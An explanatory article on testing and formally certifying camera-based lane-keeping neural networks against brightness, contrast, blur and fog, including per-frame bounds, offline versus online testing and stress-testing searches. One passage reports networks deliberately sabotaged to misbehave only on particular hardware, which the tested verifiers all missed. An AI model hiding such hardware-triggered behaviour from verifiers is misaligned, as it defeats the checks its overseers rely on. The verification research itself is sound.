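# Certifying camera-based lane keeping against brightness changes and motion blur

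## How a camera-based lane-keeping controller works and what a robustness certificate claims

A lane-keeping controller is software that steers a car to keep it in its lane. Some of these controllers rely on a single forward-facing camera, so they are exposed to image changes unrelated to the lane's position, such as those caused by a low sun, an unlit underpass, fog, or a long exposure that blurs the lane markings. A robustness certificate is a proof, or sometimes a statistical statement, that a stated property of the controller holds under every disturbance in a described set. The property is usually a limit on the steering command, and showing that the car stays in its lane is a separate, harder problem.

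Changes in light have impaired real self-steering cars. In the last days of 2016, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA set up a self-steering car on a demonstration course in Las Vegas and tuned it with recordings from the course during an unusually rainy spell. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the car drove worse once the sun came out and failed to stay in its lanes after the fences and banners around the course changed. The team retrained the network on site with images that included different lighting and different objects at the track's edge, and the car then drove well.

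### One control cycle

Each cycle begins with an exposure, during which the camera's sensor collects light for a short interval. The electronics then convert the readings into a grid of coloured pixels. Too little light makes the picture dark, and movement during the exposure blurs it.

The software then prepares the picture for the network. The 2020 version of NVIDIA's system corrects lens distortion, warps the image so that it appears to come from a standard position on the vehicle, crops away the sky, and shrinks what remains. Early versions reduced a view 53 degrees wide to 209 by 65 pixels, a resolution at which, as Bojarski and colleagues note, the full moon would be two pixels wide. By 2020 the standard input was 209 by 113 pixels and kept finer detail for the distant road than for the road close to the car. A smear five pixels long in the original frame may cover less than one pixel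 of the shrunken image, so a claim about blur needs to specify whether the blur is applied before or after shrinking.

The network turns the small image into a steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes NVIDIA's original system, in which the command is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 500 metres gives a command of magnitude 0.002. Using 1/r instead of r avoids an infinite command on a straight road, where 1/r is zero. The car turns its wheels and moves, so the camera takes its next image from a slightly different place.

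That last step closes the loop, which can correct steering errors or make them worse. A controller that has steered a little too far right receives an image from right of centre, and it will steer back if its training covered such images. In NVIDIA's first field trial, a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off, because its training images covered sideways shifts but none showed the vehicle pointing at an angle to the path. Adding rotated images fixed the problem.

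### End-to-end and modular designs

NVIDIA's network is the historical model of an end-to-end network, one that maps camera pixels directly to a steering command. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) calls it PilotNet. It has about 250,000 adjustable parameters and nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the picture to pick out local patterns, and three fully connected layers that end in a single number. Training used no labelled lane markings and reduced the squared difference between the network's command and a target command. The target was the human driver's command or, for shifted and rotated images, one that would bring the car back on course.

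In a modular design, a perception component, now usually also a neural network, locates the lane lines or estimates the car's position relative to them, and a separate controller computes the steering from that estimate. This helps a verifier because the intermediate quantity has a physical meaning. For example, the verifier can compare the estimated distance from the lane centre with the true distance. An end-to-end network provides no such quantity to check between the pixels and the steering command.

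PilotNet moved partway towards the modular design. A real car's path depends on its dynamics and geometry, the road surface and the road's sideways slope, as well as the steering angle. By 2020 the network therefore produced a desired trajectory for a separate controller to follow, instead of a steering angle. Bojarski and colleagues reported that it drove about 500 km on highways between human takeovers, on average, using one camera and no maps, radar or lidar.

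The certification studies closest to this subject still use the older kind of network, which maps pixels directly to steering. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, verify two such networks with greyscale inputs of 80 by 64 pixels. One is modelled on NVIDIA's design and the other on ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, use even smaller inputs, 84 by 28 pixels, for one of their two roads. They train a large "teacher" network, then train compact "students" to imitate it. They verify only the students, because larger networks require more computation to verify. Both studies take their images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the 2026 study, the network controls only steering, and the car travels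 at a constant 20 mph.

In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) describe deployed lane-keeping assistance as modular, with a neural network that handles perception and guides conventional control software. They name no product, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that the certified networks differ from the systems in cars on sale in architecture as well as in scale. They also warn that networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art ones. Most of the image networks in the field's annual tool contest in 2025 had fewer than ten million parameters.

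### The quantities involved

Cross-track error is the sideways distance from the centre of the vehicle to the centre of the lane. The lane budget is the cross-track error at which the car's edge reaches the lane's edge. Ghalan and colleagues simulate a Tesla Model 3 in a lane 3.5 m wide, which gives a lane budget of 0.668 m.

A perturbation set contains every image that a specified disturbance can produce from a given image, such as every version of a frame with brightness between 80% and 120% of the original. Brightness varies continuously in the mathematical description, so the set is infinite and no test programme can check every image in it.

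A per-frame bound is a proven limit on the steering output over the perturbation set of one frame. If the network outputs 0.10 on the clear image, the bound might be a proof that the output stays between 0.08 and 0.12 at every brightness in the range. Parameshwaran and Wang write the general form as

x ∈ X ⟹ F(x) ∈ A,

where X is the set of input images, F the network and A the set of acceptable outputs.

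A controller runs in closed loop when each steering command affects the next camera image. For example, if a command moves the car left, the camera films the road from further left. Replaying a recorded video through the network is not closed-loop operation, because the network's output doesn't affect the next frame.

An operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which a driving system is meant to work, such as divided highways in daylight without snow. Results from one domain may not hold in another. Ghalan and colleagues trained a network on clear images for each of two roads. The highway network kept the car in its lane in fog and was certified for that condition. The network for an urban arterial road with tighter corners let the car leave the lane on every foggy lap.

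### Four claims of rising strength

People who call a controller robust may mean any of these:

1. The steering was acceptable on the images that someone tested.
2. The steering stays within stated limits for every image in a perturbation set.
3. The car stays in its lane in a modelled closed loop.
4. The car is safe on the road.

Certifying a whole set of images, rather than only the tested ones, requires a mathematical description of the set, a numerical limit on what counts as acceptable, and a method that covers the infinitely many images between the samples. Performance can be worse in the middle of a range than at its ends. Ghalan and colleagues blended clear and foggy images from identical camera positions, with strengths from 0 (clear air) to 1 (full fog). For the clear-trained arterial network, they measured the average steering deviation along the route as a fraction of what they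 judged the car could tolerate. This fraction was 0.69 at full fog, which is within the limit, but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41, so the network would have passed a test that used only clear air and full fog.

A proven limit on steering does not by itself prove that the car stays in its lane. That also requires a model of how the vehicle responds to steering, a description of what the camera will show from every position the car might reach, and an argument about the car's behavior over time. By the same study's calculation, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole lane budget at 20 mph if it lasts 1.85 seconds. The researchers chose that duration by fitting it to simulated laps, so their comparison of steering with lane position is not a proof about the closed loop.

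On the foggy arterial road, the car left its lane during laps in full fog, where the measured deviation was within tolerance. The authors' explanation, that the deviation was excessive at intermediate strength, therefore looks incomplete. The per-frame calculation missed some effect of driving in the loop or of averaging the deviation along the route. Studies repeatedly find this kind of disagreement between offline and online tests.

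How much a certificate guarantees also depends on the limit set for the output. The safety property that Parameshwaran and Wang verify constrains only the sign of the output, so that the network must not steer right on images that call for a left turn. A network could satisfy it and still turn far too gently for the bend. Their performance properties are tighter. One requires the command to stay between −0.4 and −0.1 on images that belong to that range. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the analysis of the controller together with the vehicle to future work.

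A proof about a modelled closed loop applies to a real road only if the model resembles the world in the respects that matter. NVIDIA's team tested its networks in a simulator that warped real video to show the view from the simulated car's position. In mid-2019, scores in this simulator kept rising while driving on the road became less stable. The warping left faint distortions in the images, and the networks had learned to steer by them. To measure the effect, the team recorded one highway twice, with the human driver near the left edge of the lane and then near the right, and checked how closely the simulated car's position followed the human's. Affected networks often reproduced more than 50% of the human's offset. After the team switched its training target from the human driver's path to the labelled centre of the lane, the figure fell below 5% and road performance recovered. This was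 a failure of simulation testing, but a proof over the same warped images would have had the same flaw. Road safety also depends on other traffic, hardware faults and conditions that the model leaves out.

### Proved, refuted and unproved

A verification method is sound if the limits it computes always contain the true range of outputs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe a sound verifier as one that returns "true" only for true properties. A complete verifier returns "true" for every true property. Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. They compute limits that may be wider than necessary, and they return "unknown" when those limits exceed the threshold.

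A result of "unknown" means that a property was not proved, and it may still be true. Refuting a property requires a counterexample, an image in the set on which the network violates it, and anyone can check this by running the network. Ghalan and colleagues had both results. When they divided the range of disturbance strengths into only four pieces, one computed limit was 1.07 times the tolerance, which left the property unproved. They settled on sixteen pieces because narrower pieces give tighter limits. Narrower pieces could not help the arterial network they had trained on mixed conditions, because they found specific combinations of fog strengths, varying along the road, that pushed the average steering past the tolerance. They found the same at night. That network still drove all its laps in fog and at night without leaving the lane, because the simulator applies one strength to the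 whole road. The refutation was correct for the set they had defined, which included combinations they could not drive in the simulator.

The tool contest's scoring rules reflect the same distinctions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer. One benchmark consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

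Readers of results tables should check how each table defines "SAT" and "UNSAT". In the contest's convention, "SAT" means that a counterexample exists. Parameshwaran and Wang instead use "SAT" when a property holds and "UNSAT" whenever the tool could not show that it holds. Their table marks one safety property of the ResNet18 controller "UNSAT" for brightness between 50% and 150%, and readers cannot tell from the label alone whether the tool found a failing image or was too imprecise to decide.

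Computer arithmetic also limits soundness. Proofs usually treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the car's computer rounds, so a proof does not automatically cover the program in the car. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, and changing the order of a sum can change its result. Szász and colleagues deliberately sabotaged networks so that they detect such differences and behave badly only on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed the behaviour. The effect of rounding is likely to be far smaller in an honestly trained steering network.

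### What "certified" means

In this literature, a network is called certified if its computed limit stayed under the chosen threshold. Ghalan and colleagues explicitly say that the term has no regulatory meaning and does not imply that a vehicle is approved for road use. A certificate can be used as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, but the standards for safety cases require much more than a certificate.

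A certificate can even be true but uninformative. The same study lists four certificates for driving in clear conditions, which the researchers mark as vacuous. The method measures how far a disturbance moves the steering from the network's own output on the clear image, so in clear conditions the deviation is zero by construction. For the same reason, a network that gave the same bad steering output in clear air and in fog would show no deviation. The researchers used separate laps in clear conditions to establish that each network could drive.

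## Testing which image changes make the car leave its lane

Before engineers prove anything about a controller, they need to know which image changes can make it fail, and they can find out by testing. A test supports only the weakest of the four claims above, that the steering was acceptable on the images tried. However, tests work on networks far too large to verify, and they can include the closed loop.

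An offline test runs the network on recorded images and compares its steering with a reference. In an online test, the network drives a simulated or real vehicle in a closed loop.

### The test procedure

The tester first runs the car on every test road with clean images. The car should complete them all, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether the perturbation caused a later failure. The tester records each image with its correct steering angle, which comes from a human driver or an autopilot that knows the exact shape of the road.

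For the offline test, the tester applies one perturbation to the recorded images at low strength and then raises the strength in steps. At each step the network steers for every image, and the tester computes the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|,

where n is the number of images, θᵢ is the correct angle for image i, and θ̂ᵢ is the network's angle. Some testers, including Ghalan and colleagues, instead measure from the network's own output on the clean image, which hides any error already present there.

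In the online test, software intercepts each camera frame, perturbs it and passes it to the network while the car drives. The tester records the cross-track error and whether the car left its lane. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes an open-source tool that automates both tests. In its simplest online mode, the tool raises a perturbation's strength until the car fails or the tool has tried all five levels, then moves on to the next perturbation. This finds the lowest of the five levels at which the car fails, but it can miss a failure between two levels, like the excessive steering deviation at intermediate fog described earlier.

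### Brightness, contrast and blur in two simulators

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) made the broadest comparison of perturbations in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Their literature search returned 2,943 papers, which they read in ranked order until ten in a row added nothing new. They found 38 types of perturbation and kept 32. They dropped rotation, shear, reflection and two methods based on generative models, mostly because the results no longer looked like valid driving images. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame to compute. At 30 frames a second, the software has only 33.3 milliseconds per frame, and a slower perturbation can make the car fail for reasons unrelated to the network. They set five strengths for each remaining type by eye.

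Earlier tools tried fewer changes and tested only offline. DeepXplore (2017) altered the lighting or covered parts of the image with small rectangles. It looked for misbehaviour using neuron coverage, a measure of how many of the network's units the tests activate. DeepTest (2018) used blur, brightness and contrast, as well as geometric changes such as rotation, shifting and shear. Lambertenghi and colleagues object that these geometric changes rarely match anything a driver would meet.

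The 2025 study covers two tasks. The first is semantic segmentation, in which a network called SegFormer labels every pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on. The researchers tested it offline on computer-rendered street scenes and scored the overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. The second task combines lane keeping with cruise control, for which they used DAVE-2, a network based on NVIDIA's first design that produces steering and throttle commands from the camera image.

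They trained one DAVE-2 network for the Udacity driving simulator and another for the Donkey Car simulator, which models a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale. Each network drove ten roads, and a drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. Both networks completed all ten roads on clean images. Ten roads at five strengths make 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator, with these results:

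| Perturbation | Udacity: left lane | Udacity: timed out | Donkey Car: left lane | Donkey Car: timed out | Segmentation overlap: average (worst strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.66 (0.65) |
| Contrast | 4 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 0.66 (0.65) |
| Motion blur | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 (0.58) |
| Defocus blur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 (0.47) |
| Gaussian blur | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.58 (0.46) |
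| Low-pass filter | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.63 (0.62) |

The segmentation overlap was 0.66 on clean images. The low-pass filter, another form of blur, replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours.

Motion blur had the lowest success rate of these six perturbations in Udacity, at 84%, but the car never left its lane. All eight failures were timeouts. On the successful drives, the researchers also measured jitter, the rate at which cross-track error changes relative to the lane's width. It averaged 46.0% under motion blur, compared with 2.8% on clean images. The car was weaving within its lane, which a pass-or-fail test for lane departure would not detect.

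Contrast had the most uneven effect. It caused 24 failures in Donkey Car and five in Udacity, and it barely changed the segmentation score. The paper describes this perturbation as increasing luminance differences across the image, so it doesn't represent the washed-out picture that haze produces. The study's closest match for haze is its fog perturbation, which reduces both contrast and saturation. Fog made the car leave its lane 23 times in Udacity and five times in Donkey Car.

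For each perturbation, the paper gives an average over the five strengths and a small histogram, but no figures for individual strengths. A reader can partly reconstruct those figures from the column of standard deviations. Some entries in that column exceed 200, which is impossible for the standard deviation of a percentage, but the entries for brightness, contrast and blur all fit ten times the variance in the number of roads completed at each strength. If that reading is right, the two brightness failures in Donkey Car happened at a single strength, and the four in Udacity happened at three strengths. Contrast in Donkey Car caused no failures for at least one strength, while two other strengths accounted for at least 17 of the 24. Failures from some of the blurs look more evenly spread across strengths. In Udacity, for example, the low-pass filter caused at least one failure at every strength.

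This hints at two patterns that matter when choosing what to certify. Contrast changes may be harmless up to some level and then make the Donkey Car network fail almost completely. If so, the limit of the perturbation range matters a great deal. The low-pass filter seems to cause occasional failures throughout its range, so narrowing the range would help less.

The data support only a rough ranking of the image changes. In Donkey Car, contrast was clearly worse than brightness or any of the blurs. In Udacity, each of the six perturbations caused between zero and six lane departures in 50 drives over the same ten roads, too few to rank them. Among other image changes, swapping or inverting the colour channels caused 38 departures in Udacity and artificial snow caused 35, but in Donkey Car they caused only five and two.

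Lambertenghi and colleagues think the cause is probably how the simulators move the car. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car uses a simpler model that converts commands directly into motion. The two networks also had different training data, so the study can't separate the simulator's effect from the network's. Each ranking from these tests applies to one network in one simulator, and the strength scale differs between perturbations.

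The segmentation results cannot replace driving tests either. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the picture, cut the average segmentation overlap from 0.66 to 0.41, one of the two worst results. With the same noise, the driving networks completed 96% of drives in Udacity and all drives in Donkey Car. Zigzag lines drawn over the image increased jitter but caused no failed drives in either simulator, although the paper claims that every type of perturbation exposed failures.

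The 2026 paper on PerturbationDrive extends these measurements to 2,450 scenarios, with 49 perturbations at five strengths on ten roads. Each road has eight 25-metre segments, with bends of up to 35 degrees between them, and the car could complete all ten roads on clean images. Leonhard and colleagues used the results to rank the perturbations by how badly they degraded a DAVE-2 network. The paper gives neither the ranking nor the failure rates, so it doesn't show how brightness, contrast and blur rank against each other.

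### What retraining on perturbed images gained

An engineer who finds a weakness can add perturbed images to the training data. Lambertenghi and colleagues tried this in the Udacity simulator. A DAVE-2 network drove two new roads under the perturbations at all five strengths, while an expert controller that knew the path of the road calculated the correct commands in the background. The researchers trained the network on these images and commands for one more pass, then tested it on separate roads in simulated weather and light not used in training.

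The retrained network did better in every condition. Its success rate rose from 21% to 78% in both of the simulator's night scenes, "moonshine" and "starry", from 57% to 64% at dawn, and from 14% to 57% in fog. The night results are encouraging for robustness to darkness because those scenes change the lighting of the simulated world, not just the pixel values.

In the largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark, overcast sky, the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper lists seven failures before retraining in that condition, and all the other success rates match a total of 14 roads (the text gives 15). Seven failures on 14 roads would be a 50% success rate, so the gain would be about 35 percentage points.

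It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the perturbations. The success rate on clean images rose too, from 64% to 78%, and the retrained network's training data included two additional roads. The researchers did not train a comparison network on the same extra driving without perturbations. They also did not retrain on one perturbation at a time, so the separate contributions of brightness and blur are unknown.

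Retraining also seems to have made the steering less smooth. On clean images, jitter rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. Since jitter is measured only on successful drives, the 5.2% may include harder roads that the original network failed to finish. Retraining improved segmentation too, raising the overlap in rain from 0.385 to 0.650.

### Why a network can pass offline and fail online

An offline test would be enough if small steering errors on recorded images reliably meant that the car stayed in its lane. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* with Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three steering networks from a public competition. They used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, to generate 90 scenarios with varied roads, weather, traffic and surroundings. A network passed the offline test if its mean absolute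 error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if it kept the car within about one metre of the lane's centre.

The offline and online verdicts differed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed offline but left the permitted zone when it drove. In the other two, it narrowly failed offline but passed online, and the researchers found that the road was too short for the deviation to grow.

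In one scenario, the steering error was below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane because its sideways drift added up over time. At 30 km/h, a car covers 8.3 metres each second. If it points one degree away from the lane's direction, it drifts sideways by about 15 centimetres each second and is 1.5 metres off after about ten seconds. A persistent steering error also keeps turning the car, so the drift gets faster.

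The sign of the error therefore matters, and the mean absolute error ignores it. A network that steers one degree too far left and one degree too far right on alternate frames has the same mean absolute error as one that always steers one degree too far left. The first car wobbles slightly, while the second leaves its lane unless the network corrects the drift. Whether it does depends on how it handles images from off-centre positions, which are rare in recordings of good driving.

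The exact disagreement rates are less informative about steering networks in general. All three networks were trained on real road footage, and each failed 72 to 76 of the 90 online scenarios in PreScan. With so many online failures, the disagreement rate mostly reflects how often the average error fell below 2.5 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues argue that halving this threshold would change the counts but not the conclusion.

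They also looked for conditions, such as a straight road or a certain kind of weather, under which an offline test could replace an online one. Their best rule predicted agreement correctly 71% of the time, give or take ten percentage points. The rules differed between the networks, so a rule for Autumn would be of little use for testing Komanda.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) qualify the finding in a later replication, *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. They re-examined the first version of this work, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019), which covered only Autumn and Chauffeur, and had two main objections to the comparison.

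One problem was that the reference angles came from an autopilot that took a different path from the network's and so saw different images. The other was that averaging the error over a whole scenario can hide the moment of failure. If a network is wrong by half a degree for 57 seconds and by 20 degrees for the last three, its average error is about 1.5 degrees, so it passes.

Stocco and colleagues trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for a small Donkey Car, both in simulation and on a physical 11-metre track. Each of the four resulting networks drove one lap with each of 18 image corruptions, including blur and changes in luminance. The car left the road on all 72 laps, while four laps on clean images ended without a failure. For each failure, the researchers analysed only the 63 frames from the preceding three seconds. They matched each frame to the most similar training image and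 used the human driver's steering angle for that image as the reference.

With this method, the offline and online verdicts mostly agreed on both the simulated and the physical car. In most of the failing laps, there were large steering errors in the frames just before the car left the road. This suggests that departures don't usually come from a long series of individually harmless errors.

However, the replication doesn't show that offline testing can predict departures. The researchers could pick out the crucial three seconds only because the car had already driven and failed. Someone with only a recording of good driving doesn't have those images. The researchers also compared laps that all failed with laps that all succeeded, leaving out the borderline cases where the two kinds of test are most likely to disagree.

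The two results are compatible. Small errors can move the car to a position where the network receives images unlike its training images, and it may then make large errors. NVIDIA's early robot drifted off its path in a similar way. A per-frame error bound improves on an average error, but it doesn't cover these off-centre images if all the frames come from good driving.

### Searching for the likeliest sequence that ends in failure

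The driving tests above hold one perturbation at a fixed strength for the whole drive. On a real road the disturbance changes from moment to moment, as when a car passes through the shadows of trees, and some failures may require a particular sequence of changes. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applies this method to a simulated light aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The task resembles lane keeping. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, and the controller receives one image per second.

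The search has to solve this problem:

maximise p(a₀) · p(a₁) · … · p(aₜ₋₁), subject to failure at step t,

where aᵢ is the disturbance at step i and p(aᵢ) is its assumed probability. Failure means that the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the centreline. A search algorithm learns by trial and error in the simulator. It pays a small cost for each disturbance, larger for less probable ones, and a very large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

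The network's input is only 8 by 16 pixels, but choosing a separate change for every pixel would still make the search too large to be practical. Instead, the researchers chose only a strength δ and a direction in which to push the steering at each step. Marabou, a neural network verification tool, then calculated the image change that moved the steering furthest in that direction without altering any pixel by more than δ. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so a δ of 0.03 allowed each pixel to change by up to 3% of the full range.

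In 400 runs with undisturbed images and random starting positions, the aircraft was never more than about one metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. With disturbances, the search found no failure at a δ of 0.027, but at 0.028 it found one that took 26 steps. At 0.040 the aircraft left the taxiway after 11 steps.

At δ = 0.035, the search caused a failure by first turning the aircraft one way and then swinging it hard the other way. Pushing the steering in one direction throughout was not enough, so a test with constant disturbances would have missed this failure. Random noise would have missed it too. When the researchers replaced Marabou's calculation with the most effective of 5,000 random image changes at each step, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline at the same δ.

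Which failure is most likely depends on the assumed probabilities. Julian and colleagues assumed that disturbances follow a normal distribution, with small ones more common than large ones, and that each step is independent of the one before. Under these assumptions, the 11-step failure at 0.040 was more probable than the 26-step failure at 0.028. But a shadow or a low sun usually affects many frames in a row, so the independence assumption makes such long disturbances look rarer than they are.

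The pixel changes also differ from a change in brightness or a blur, because each pixel could vary separately. The controller shifted each image to a fixed average brightness, which removes most of the effect of a uniform brightness shift. Searching over brightness alone would be simpler, because one number describes the disturbance and the search wouldn't need Marabou. PerturbationDrive is a step toward this, since it can search over combinations of road shape, perturbation type and strength, but it doesn't vary the strength from frame to frame within a drive. If either kind of search finds no failure, the sequences it didn't try could still cause one.

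The taxiway thresholds apply only to that small network and simulated aircraft, but the search also showed where the controller was weak. The disturbances darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges until they were hard to see, and made the aircraft cross the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, where it was easiest to cause errors in the network's output. The researchers then ran the same disturbance policy from other starting points. The aircraft reached the taxiway's edge when it crossed the centreline between dashes, and stayed on the taxiway otherwise.

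## Describing brightness, contrast and motion blur mathematically

A drop in light or a movement of the camera changes all the pixels together, unlike the separate pixel changes in the taxiway search. To prove something about such a change, an engineer needs a formula that turns the original image and a few numbers into the disturbed image. If the formula can't produce a real image, the proof doesn't apply to that image, however precise the verifier is.

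Below, x is an image with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The examples use a value of 0.30 for the road surface and 0.70 for the lane line, a difference of 0.40.

### Brightness, contrast and clipping

Additive brightness adds the same number to every pixel:

x′ = x + b, with −β ≤ b ≤ β.

Multiplicative brightness scales every pixel by a gain a:

x′ = ax.

A range of 80% to 120% of the original brightness means a gain between 0.8 and 1.2. Contrast stretches or squeezes the pixel values around a fixed level μ:

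x′ = μ + c(x − μ), with 1 − γ ≤ c ≤ 1 + γ.

Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, use the additive and contrast formulas for an experimental Airbus network. They fix μ at 0.2585 for every image. Halving c therefore lowers an image's mean from 0.50 to 0.38, so the contrast change also darkens the picture.

The contrast formula rearranges to cx + (1 − c)μ, which multiplies x by a gain and adds a constant. All three formulas are special cases of x′ = ax + b, but papers label them differently. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, call the gain "contrast" and the constant "brightness". Two certificates for "contrast" may therefore cover different images, so comparing them requires checking the formula behind each.

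| Change | Road | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Add 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Add 0.4, then clip | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Gain of 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Contrast of 0.5 about 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Clipping replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, because a pixel can't be whiter than white or blacker than black. Verifiers can handle this step because it equals

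ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1),

where z is the unclipped value and ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. For z = 1.1 the formula gives 1.1 − 0.1 = 1, for z = −0.2 it gives 0, and between 0 and 1 it returns z. Many neural networks already consist largely of ReLU operations. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, therefore write gain, shift and clipping as one extra layer in front of the network. The image's pixel values become constants inside that layer, and the only unknowns are the gain and the shift.

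Elboher and colleagues' formulas omit clipping, so a proof based on them can miss images that the camera would deliver. For example, adding 0.4 without clipping gives a road value of 0.70 and a line value of 1.10, whereas the camera would deliver 0.70 and 1.00. No additive shift without clipping produces that pair, so the proof does not cover the clipped image.

Clipping before shrinking the image also gives a different result from clipping afterwards. Suppose shrinking averages two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.1, and the brightness shift is 0.3. Shifting and clipping first gives 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.7. Shrinking first gives 0.5, which the shift raises to 0.8.

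For additive brightness alone, an engineer may not need a proof. Most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so only 511 shifts, from −255 to 255, can produce different images. Pei and colleagues run the network on every one. For their gain formula, they need to test at most 65,536 values per image. This approach works with networks of any size, but the number of images multiplies when changes combine. Pairing every gain with every shift produces up to about 33 million images for a single frame. The approach also requires the change to act on whole-number pixels, unlike the continuous changes in the formulas above.

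### Why a digital shift differs from a change of exposure

The formulas apply arithmetic to a finished image. A real change in light happens before the sensor records the image and the camera's software processes it, so its effect differs from the formulas in four ways.

**Tone mapping.** Cameras usually brighten dark tones relative to light ones when they convert sensor readings into pixel values. A common approximation raises the amount of light to the power 1/2.2. Under that curve, halving the pixel values corresponds to keeping about 22% of the light, and scaling them to between 80% and 120% of their original values corresponds to scaling the light to between about 61% and 149%. Many cameras also adjust different parts of the picture differently, which no single gain can reproduce.

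If a low sun saturates the pixels of both the road and the line at 1.0, digital darkening turns both the same grey and the line stays invisible. A shorter camera exposure could have recorded the difference.

The number of photons a pixel collects varies at random by roughly its square root, which appears as noise. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1%, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. Darkening a bright picture digitally leaves its noise at about 1% of the signal, so the result is much cleaner than a real picture taken in the dark. This difference could matter, since Elboher and colleagues found their runway network considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. They can imitate a dark, noisy picture better by combining their additive shift with a small independent change in each pixel. Their contrast encoding doesn't allow this directly,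 because the combination would multiply two unknowns.

As the light fades, a camera with automatic exposure lengthens the exposure or amplifies the signal. The image may stay equally bright while blur or noise increases. A controller certified separately for dark images and for blurred images is not thereby certified for images that are both.

Lighting can also change unevenly across an image. In Ghalan and colleagues' night scenes, the simulated car's headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker, which a uniform gain or shift can't reproduce.

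### Motion blur as an average along a path

While the shutter is open, the scene moves across the sensor and each pixel adds up the light that falls on it. If u(t) is the displacement at time t and the exposure lasts T, the blurred value at position p is

y(p) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ x(p + u(t)) dt.

On a grid of pixels, the integral becomes a weighted average of neighbours. The blur kernel k holds the weights, and applying it at every pixel is a convolution, written k∗x:

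(k∗x)[i, j] = Σ k[m, n] · x[i + m, j + n].

The blur weights add up to 1, which keeps the overall brightness unchanged. For steady movement in a straight line, they are equal along a segment of length L = vT, where v is the speed across the image and T is the exposure time. *Estimation of Motion Parameters for Ultrasound Images Using Motion Blur Invariants* (2020) gives this standard form. *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) also allows the speed to vary during the exposure, which makes the weights unequal.

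Equal weights are a reasonable default for a car, whose camera has little time to change direction in a few milliseconds. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) used equal weights to make their synthetic blur resemble real blur. When they let every pixel have its own freely chosen kernel, the images looked noisy rather than blurred. In *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow (2020) also generate curved paths, ranging from nervous shaking to nearly straight lines, because straight kernels miss much of the blur from hand-held cameras.

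The blur kernel should be centred on the original pixel. Sayed and Brostow note that a blur path leading away from the centre also shifts the objects, so the labels no longer match the image. In lane keeping, a five-pixel kernel that extends only to one side moves the lane line by two pixels. For the camera in the example below, this is equivalent to moving a line 10 m ahead sideways by about 6 cm. The correct steering then changes slightly, so the blur is no longer purely a perturbation.

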